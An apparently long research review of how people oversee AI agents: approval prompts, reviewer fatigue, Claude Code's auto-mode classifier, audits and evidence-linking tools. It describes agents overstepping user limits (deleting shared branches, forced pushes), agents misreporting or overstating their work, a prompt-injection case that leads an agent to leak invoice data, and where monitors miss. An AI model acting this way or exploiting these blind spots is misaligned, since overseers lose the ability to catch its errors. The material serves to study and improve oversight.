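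Fourteen researchers reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat workspace, both of which included the complete transcript. Participants reported that Atlas gave them a clearer view of the agent's decisions and of how its work related to the research goal. These self-reports don't show whether they caught more errors.

### The same facts as a log and as a statement

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the experiment that comes closest to the missing comparison. In it, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke a restriction that the user had set.

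In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

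Each participant used one of four displays. The table shows the published results converted into catch rates and false refusal rates, with d′ measuring how well people told harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Display | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| The action with its exact inputs | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Inputs, the user's restriction and a chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
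| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |

For the invoice scenario, the statement in the last row was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The statement came from recorded events rather than the agent's own account, and it linked to those events. It didn't label the action a violation, so participants still had to compare the action with the restriction.

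Most of the improvement came from giving people the inputs, the restriction and the log, which together raised the catch rate by 22.5 points over the short description. This seems to conflict with the poor results for full traces in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. A likely explanation is that the log contained facts people needed and couldn't get from the request, while the reasoning traces in that experiment only added arguments about a problem people could already see.

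The catch rate was another eight percentage points higher with the statement. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement may therefore have had no benefit. People who saw it also refused slightly more of the harmless requests, so the catch rate may have been higher partly because they were more willing to refuse requests in general. The researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

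The runs in this experiment had at most 12 steps, so their logs were short enough for anyone to read. In the longest runs, people approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests with the log and 13 of 60 with the statement. These groups are too small to show that the statement helps more as runs get longer, but a log of 2,000 tool calls would probably be less useful than a log of 12. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved as many unsafe requests with the statement as with the log (7 of 30 with each), perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

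The experiment also differs from the invoice gate in that each participant judged one action at a time and saw all the relevant facts, rather than approving a ranked list that left out 388 items. Another approval experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, doesn't fill this gap because all its participants saw the same descriptions of the agent's actions.

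Every statement that participants saw was correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that would have to produce such statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who relied on the statement would get no warning about the seven missed violations, and the experiment doesn't show whether she would find them in the log herself.

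## Reading time, mental load and repeated approvals

A fuller record helps only if the reviewer has time to read it. Suppose she needs 3 seconds for each log entry and 40 seconds for each invoice on the ranked list. Both figures are invented, and 3 seconds is quick for an entry that contains a command and its result.

| | Full log | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Items in one run | 2,000 entries | 12 invoices |
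| Time per item | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Time for one run | 100 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time for ten runs a day | 16.7 hours | 80 minutes |

Reading every log would take slightly more than two full-time reviewers. A single reviewer who read all ten logs in eight hours would have 1.4 seconds per entry.

If she reads only the lists, she has 400 minutes of the day left, or 40 minutes per run, which is enough to check another 60 invoices from below the cut-off or read 800 log entries. So the short list can leave her time to read some of the log, as long as nobody fills it with more requests.

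### How a queue builds up

Suppose other agents start sending her lists of the same length. In a simple model of a queue, requests arrive at random times and some take longer to review than others. The average time from a request to its answer is then

T = s / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time, here 8 minutes, and u is the share of her working day that the requests take up.

| Requests per eight-hour day | Share of her time | Average time to an answer |
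|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 50% | 16 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 80 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 160 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing |

These are long-run averages for a queue in which unanswered requests carry over to the next morning. When she is near capacity, three more requests a day double the delay.

By the same formula, if she spends only 4 minutes on each list when 57 arrive per day, the average time to an answer falls from 160 minutes to less than 8. Hurrying is tempting because everyone waiting notices the improvement at once, while the faults she misses may take months to be discovered.

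In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public repositories. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. From the earlier to the later half, the median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. People also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last reviews than in their first.

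Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers under a growing workload began approving by reflex. They point out that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (rho = −0.56), whereas people who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But a comment usually records a problem, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality.

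Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in these repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. That makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general, but it doesn't show whether they had stopped reading the agents' code or the agents' code had improved.

### What the reviewer has to keep in mind

The 40 seconds per invoice cover only the judgement. A reviewer coming from other work first has to remember what the run was for and how far it has got. If this takes 5 minutes (also an invented figure), reviewing 12 invoices at a single gate takes her 13 minutes. If the agent interrupts her separately for each invoice, the same 12 judgements take 68 minutes.

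Mitchell and colleagues write that at each decision, the reviewer has to keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, along with the possible consequences of approving. They argue that current interfaces aren't designed to support this load on working memory. They wrote a position paper that draws on other people's research, including Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with developers, so it includes no measurements of how long regaining context takes or how many errors it causes.

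Combining the 12 invoices in one request interrupts the reviewer less often but gives her more to remember. By the eleventh invoice, she may have forgotten that the second came from the same supplier. A screen can reduce this load by grouping related invoices and listing the steps the agent has finished, but she still needs the expertise to judge what it shows.

People supervising an agent can stop paying attention once it starts work, so watching it may not prepare them to review the result. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers while a coding agent called Cline wrote a script to copy data between Excel files. All four were attentive during planning, and three carefully read the conversation and the plan. Once the agent began to work, two of the engineers looked around the room until it produced a result or a question.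 When the Excel file looked right, they did not review the code.

Although the four engineers had sat in front of the whole run, none could say afterwards how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. A study of four people doing one task can't establish how common this is. People also don't need to count functions to know that a script works, and Catalan and colleagues didn't test whether the engineers would have caught an error.

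### Staying alert when faults are rare

A reviewer who has plenty of time and knows the context can still miss a fault because faults are rare. In classic vigilance experiments, people missed brief signals if their attention lapsed at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because the image stays in view until the expert moves on. An approval request also stays on the screen until the reviewer responds.

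People miss rare targets even under these conditions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session, so half the images they read showed cancer.

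| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy images reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory cases weren't real patients awaiting a result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, but detection was better there.

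These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were somewhat worse at telling healthy images from cancers in the clinic. They also needed more convincing there before they reported a cancer. By the formula used earlier for reviewers, c was about −0.2 in the clinic and +0.3 in the laboratory. A negative c means a leaning towards accepting, which here is passing an image as healthy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large change in willingness to report a target (g = 1.80). The change in d′ was small and could have been due to chance (g = 0.13).

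A reviewer who rarely sees a fault may still be able to recognise one, but demand stronger evidence before she refuses approval. This is often sensible, because an ambiguous sign of a very rare fault is usually a false alarm, but less so where a wrong approval does far more damage than a delay.

The size of the effect at approval gates is uncertain. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, feedback that reviewers seldom get. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, misses didn't increase when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

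If the effect does carry over, a ranked list has an advantage besides saving reading time, because faults are more common among the items the reviewer sees. In the invoice run, eight of the 12 listed invoices were faulty, compared with one in forty across all 400. Permission prompts are more like the full set of invoices, since an agent can ask about dozens of harmless commands before it proposes a harmful one.

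Slowing people down may not solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forced slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. (Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did help.)

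### What a high approval rate can prove

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says such a high rate suggests that many users click without reviewing.

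The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 1% of prompts deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, a higher rate than Claude Code's users have. Here are four invented reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful prompts refused | Sound prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
| Catches everything but is too cautious | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
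| Refuses 3% at random | 0.3 of 10, on average | 29.7 of 990, on average | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 100% |

A reviewer with a 97% approval rate may catch every harmful prompt or almost none. Harmful prompts are so rare here that if the catch rate fell from 100% to zero, the approval rate would rise by only one percentage point. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean either that users became less careful or that the agent proposed fewer objectionable commands.

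Interviews give better reasons to doubt that an approval reflects a careful review. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. A tool that learns what to allow from past decisions could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people also deliberately checked less when the stakes seemed low, and at other times checked less without noticing.

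Many users also try to avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. About half of the active users of its command-line version have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes similar behaviour to sessions with hundreds of prompts. These choices show that people find the prompts a burden, but they don't show how carefully people read the remaining prompts.

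People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, rather than by approving prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

### The planted dangerous command

Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

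Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The rest of the table follows from these counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command whenever either the people or the classifier objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. In this test, human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Reviewers might do better if they saw only a few commands, each flagged as suspicious.

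The overall catch rate has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%, which is narrow because there were so many testers. The larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like developers at work. They had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk, and they may have wanted mainly to finish the session. But people can also be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

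Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, a week before making it the default for many customers. It gives no false refusal rate for either side in the experiment, so nobody can calculate d′. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also suit the classifier particularly well. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company said then that auto mode wasn't a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

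The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate during a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

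Fatigue can't explain the 17%, however, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early in a session. In the experiment that varied how an agent's request was displayed, volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of the harmful requests. Half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The rarity of harmful prompts may account for part of the gap, although the tasks and the people also differed.

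Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages depend on which sessions the systems flagged. Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the release, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting instructions hidden in web pages and files.

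### Fewer and larger questions

One response to these results is to keep human review but request fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on her first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when she was sent all 125 actions in the test set, compared with 42% when she was sent only the riskiest 64%.

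The paper acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve it assumes. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check with a much less reliable reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, and the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 and 5% after that. If harmful requests are equally likely to come at any point, she catches 8% overall. If software sends her only the 20 requests it rates riskiest, she catches 17% of the harmful ones among them. The filter therefore helps if those 20 include more than about half of all the harmful requests. This assumes the number of prompts caused the decline, and she misses most of the harmful requests either way.

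A pipeline can also replace many small approvals with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial systems, gives plan approval as an example. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a batch. Anthropic's data at first seem to support this approach, because Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

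But people can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with attention. A developer may send back a safe plan because she prefers a different library. A plan also contains more to object to than a single prompt does. If people had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39) while reading each step no more critically than they would a single prompt.

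Plans also usually give more information. The survey found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while a plan explains what the agent intends to do. The higher rejection rate may come from this explanation rather than from asking fewer questions. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a separate prompt for others. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people trusted a flawed currency plan, so people may not always read plans carefully.

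A careless answer also does more harm when it approves a whole batch of actions, so batches make most sense for work that can still be undone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests confirming the goal before the agent starts and making mistakes recoverable, so that people don't have to catch every one in advance. Both are proposals for future studies to test.

### Losing the ability to judge

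Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks may help a tired reviewer, but they do less for one who has forgotten how to do the work. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, though the operator still has to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

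An invoice clerk who has matched thousands of orders by hand may know that one supplier always bills freight separately and another often sends duplicates in December. After two years of approving lists, she may no longer notice when a pattern is wrong. A new colleague who has only ever approved lists may never learn the patterns. Mitchell and colleagues consider this failure to learn especially serious, because people need to know how to do a task to take over when automation fails.

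Their evidence is second-hand and mostly from other settings. It includes self-reports by people who use AI at work and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that reviewers at approval gates catch fewer errors after a year than at the start. Reviewing is also practice, and a reviewer who learns which of her approvals turned out badly may get better at spotting an agent's typical mistakes.

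Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's "yes" counts as a success. Training could then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The paper presents this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed.

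The paper recommends, among other remedies, that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the invoice clerk, matching 40 invoices by hand each month would take two hours, at three minutes each.

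## Keeping the full log in use behind the summary

A company that shows its reviewers only a summary can still use the full log in four ways. A reviewer can open the evidence for a single claim, an auditor can read whole runs chosen at random, software can check the agent's actions, and investigators can work out what went wrong after an incident. Opening the evidence for one claim takes the least time, if the summary links each claim to the right entries among the 2,000.

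### From a claim to its evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that a claim about an action should link to the tool call that carried it out, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. If the log contains no verifying action, the interface could mark the claim. For the invoice run, this might look as follows:

| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the log | On the reviewer's screen |
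|---|---|---|
| "I wrote the hold list." | The call that saved the list | A link to the call |
| "I opened all 400 delivery notes." | 350 calls that opened a note | A link to the 350 calls and a warning about the other 50 |
| "The amounts match the orders, except on these 12." | A run of the matching script after its last correction | A link to the script's inputs and output |
| "The suppliers' bank details are correct." | No call that compared them with anything | "No check found" |

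The mark in the last row means only that the agent never checked the bank details, which may still be correct. A link shows only that a check ran, so the reviewer also needs to see the check's inputs. A check counts only if it ran after the last change to the item it checked.

### Two systems that build the links

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds such links for coding agents. The system saves an unaltered copy of the session, and fixed code splits the copy into messages, tool calls and results. The code also records when it can't interpret a line, so the gap stays visible. A language model then groups related records into steps and connects them. For example, it can link a step that produced a file to a later step that checked it, and link that check to the claim its result supports. A reviewer can follow these connections from the claim back to a table, code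 change or test output.

In one of the two demonstrations, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard with its own test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the links let a reviewer see which tests covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

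Kim and colleagues didn't test LEDGER with reviewers or measure how often its links are right. They warn that the model's links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they leave highlighting unsupported claims to future work. A claim may have no link because the agent skipped the check or because the model failed to find it, so the reviewer has to look at the underlying records to tell which.

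Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) did test their system, *HANSEL*, with people. It helps users check the work of agents that browse the web. In 96 runs, the agents took about 12 steps each, and two researchers judged that only a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. HANSEL uses a model to pick out the pages behind the answer, reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters restored, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit searched in Highland Park instead. A user could notice the wrong location on the restored page and correct it there, whereas an ordinary link might have opened the page without the agent's search terms and filters.

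Judging by the published rates, the model found 182 of the 211 pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and added 45 others. It also sometimes treated its own reasoning as text on a page.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with a chat interface that had source links. Both interfaces included the full list of the agent's steps. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

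| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time for correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL saved time, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy, and the same may have happened with the linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. Faster checks would help a reviewer at a gate more if she used the saved time to check more claims than if she only became more confident in the same mistakes.

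A reviewer can also learn from an empty evidence screen. In another run, the agent was asked which wheelchair-accessible bar is closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and it answered from "domain knowledge" without relying on any page. Zhang and colleagues point out that HANSEL would have no pages to show, which would make the lack of evidence easy to notice.

Reopening live pages works less well for an auditor six months later because the website may have changed, so she needs a stored copy of what the agent received.

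Another option is for the agent to create the links as it writes. In *TRACER* (2026), the model attaches to each sentence the tool result meant to support it. This removes the need to search for evidence later, but someone still has to check that the evidence supports the sentence, because the agent chose it.

### Spot checks and rules of thumb

Links help only if reviewers open them. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed rarely watched their agents work, and most relied on partial checks of the result. The interviews revealed four rules of thumb, each listed here with an example and a way it can fail.

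| Rule of thumb | Example from the interviews | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is a reliable guide to the work | One developer checks the plan and doesn't care what the agent does in between | The agent departs from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Another reads the test results because that is easier than reading the code | The tests miss the fault, or never ran |
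| A quick look reveals problems | Another looks over the name and inputs of each function before sharing code | The fault looks normal |
| On unfamiliar ground, it is reasonable to trust the agent | Another released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month | The reviewer can't recognise the error |

The first rule is riskiest when the agent has abandoned its plan, because its report then tends to drift back towards that plan.

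Dhanorkar and Passi regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviewees also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while others let their agents work freely on prototypes. That seems a sensible use of limited time, but people make spot checks where they expect trouble, so these checks are poor at finding unexpected failures and can't provide an error rate for all runs.

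Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so practice may have changed since.

### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. Suppose the invoice agent runs ten times a day, or 2,500 times a year, and code gives each finished run a 5% chance of a full audit. The auditor then reads about 125 logs a year, which takes roughly 200 hours at 100 minutes each. If 20 of the year's runs are bad, the chance that the audit selects at least one of them is

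1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

But the auditor may read a bad run without noticing what is wrong. If she recognises the fault in half of the bad runs she reads, each bad run has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of discovery. The chance that she discovers at least one is then

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

Halving the 64% gives 32%, which is too low because the audit sometimes selects several bad runs and gives her more than one chance.

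| Bad runs in the year | Chance that the audit selects at least one | Chance that she discovers at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

Random audits nearly always miss a single bad run. The company would have to audit half of all runs to have an even chance of selecting it, and the auditor might still miss the fault. Random audits are better suited to failures that recur. If the agent misreads the same price list every week, finding one case can lead the company to all the others. Audits also happen after the payment, so a company that fears one disastrous transfer has to stop it at the approval gate.

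If a year of audits finds no faults, there could still have been nearly 60 bad runs (at 95% confidence), even if the auditor never misses a fault. If she misses half, there could have been nearly 120. Faults are also easier to miss when they are rare, and fewer than one in a hundred of her logs contains one.

### Automated checks in Claude Code

Software can check far more actions than an auditor can. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before they run, so it can block one instead of only reporting it afterwards. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

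In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier did not check tools that only read data, actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, or edits to files inside the project, which users can review through version control. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tools' results, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it received only the tool calls, it missed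 the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly requested.

Without the tools' results, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up. At the invoice gate, a similar classifier might stop a payment that nobody had authorised, but it couldn't detect that the agent had compared an invoice with the wrong order. It checks whether the agent has permission, so a company needs other checks to find out whether the work is right.

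More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

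The check has two stages. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons about the action at length and decides again only if the first decision is to block. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead.

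| Anthropic's tests, March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic accepts this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid. With both stages, the agent usually needs one more attempt after a false alarm.

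The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and the classifier may miss more of the overreach that nobody noticed. A later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's experiment with testers, but clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to judge than an agent's well-meant overreach. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments.

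### When the agent and its checker make the same mistake

Suppose the invoice agent misjudges ten invoices, and a second model that caught 80% of other errors in earlier tests checks all 400. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, about two of the ten errors get through. But suppose eight of the ten happened because the agent read the date 03/04 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March. If the second model reads the date the same way, it misses all eight. Even if it still catches 80% of other errors, an average of 8.4 of the ten get through.

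Related models probably share more of these misreadings than unrelated ones, but there is little direct evidence from agents' work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their model judge was lenient towards agents. They also used a model from the same family as most of those agents for other steps of the analysis, and they cite research showing that models can favour their own output. They planned a comparison with an unrelated model but didn't run it, so we can't tell from their data whether a shared model family contributed to the leniency.

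Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps them from influencing the classifier, but it doesn't help if both models misinterpret a request in the same way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved for consent. For instance, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a forced push. An agent that attempts one may have made the same mistake, though Anthropic didn't test whether an unrelated model would have judged better.

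The experiment with planted commands can't settle this either, because the researchers chose the commands. A better test would collect mistakes the agent made on its own and compare how many of them a related model and an unrelated model catch.

One of Dhanorkar and Passi's interviewees gives the same prompt to two different agents and feels more confident when they agree. Agreement is reassuring to the extent that the agents tend to make different mistakes. A company can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on a model's interpretation. For the misread dates, it could ask the suppliers for statements of account and use ordinary code to compare them with the invoices.

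### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators start from the harm and work backwards. Suppose a supplier complains in June that it never received €18,000, which the company had paid into a stranger's account in March. The March summary lists the invoice as sound, but investigators find the tool call that changed the account number in the log and, before it, an e-mail announcing "new bank details". They can then search forwards from that e-mail for other payments that relied on the same sender.

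Reading everything in order may take too long. Suppose a larger incident involving many agents leaves 70,000 messages and files. At 3 seconds per item, one person would need more than seven eight-hour days just to glance at each one.

Software can help by finding out which tool calls depended on which earlier results. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe a prototype that does this with a finished log. It collects identifying strings from each result, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers, and looks for them in later calls. In simplified notation, it links result j to call i if

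K(j) ∩ R(i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here K(j) is the set of identifying strings from result j, and R(i) is the set of references in the inputs of call i. The two sets must share at least one string, and result j must come before call i. Weaker matches, such as shared search terms, remain candidates, and a language model can suggest changes to the links. The prototype keeps these kinds of evidence separate, so an investigator can see which links come from exact matches. Even an exact match doesn't prove that one step caused another, because two calls can mention the same supplier for unrelated reasons.

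AgentTrails can also combine several runs and show where they diverge, which could help investigators compare the March run with a normal one. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true dependencies by hand in ten runs, but they haven't yet published how many of these the software finds. They also haven't assessed it on very long logs.

Software can't recover records that the company didn't keep. Whatever the law requires, the company needs to store the agent's tool calls and their results, including the e-mail as the agent received it, where the agent can't alter them. It also needs a copy of the screen the reviewer saw when she gave her approval. Without that copy, investigators can't tell whether she overlooked the new account number or was never shown it.

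## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Investigations start from harm that somebody noticed, so a company can't use them to measure how often its reviewers approve errors. That requires cases with a known right answer, which researchers create by planting errors in an agent's work. A company can do the same at its own approval gate.

### Silent and visible failures

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's first version was correct for two functions and wrong for four. Two of the wrong versions failed the automatic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two each contained a silent defect, an error in work that looks finished and passes the visible checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing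 in a function, participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and make changes.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished function at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

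More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

### Three measures of oversight

The study measured oversight in three ways, with very different results for the same silent defects.

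| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully participants thought they had checked | Average confidence of 4.1 out of 5 |
| Behavioural oversight | Visible actions, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running tests | Checks beyond the compulsory one in 65 of 71 cases |
| Effective oversight | Whether participants found and fixed the defect | 28 of 71 cases |

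These reviewers were confident and made extra checks in 92% of cases, but 61% of the defects were still in the code. Surveys and activity logs alone would not have revealed the remaining defects. Of these measures, only effective oversight shows whether anyone dealt with an error, because it compares the result with a known error.

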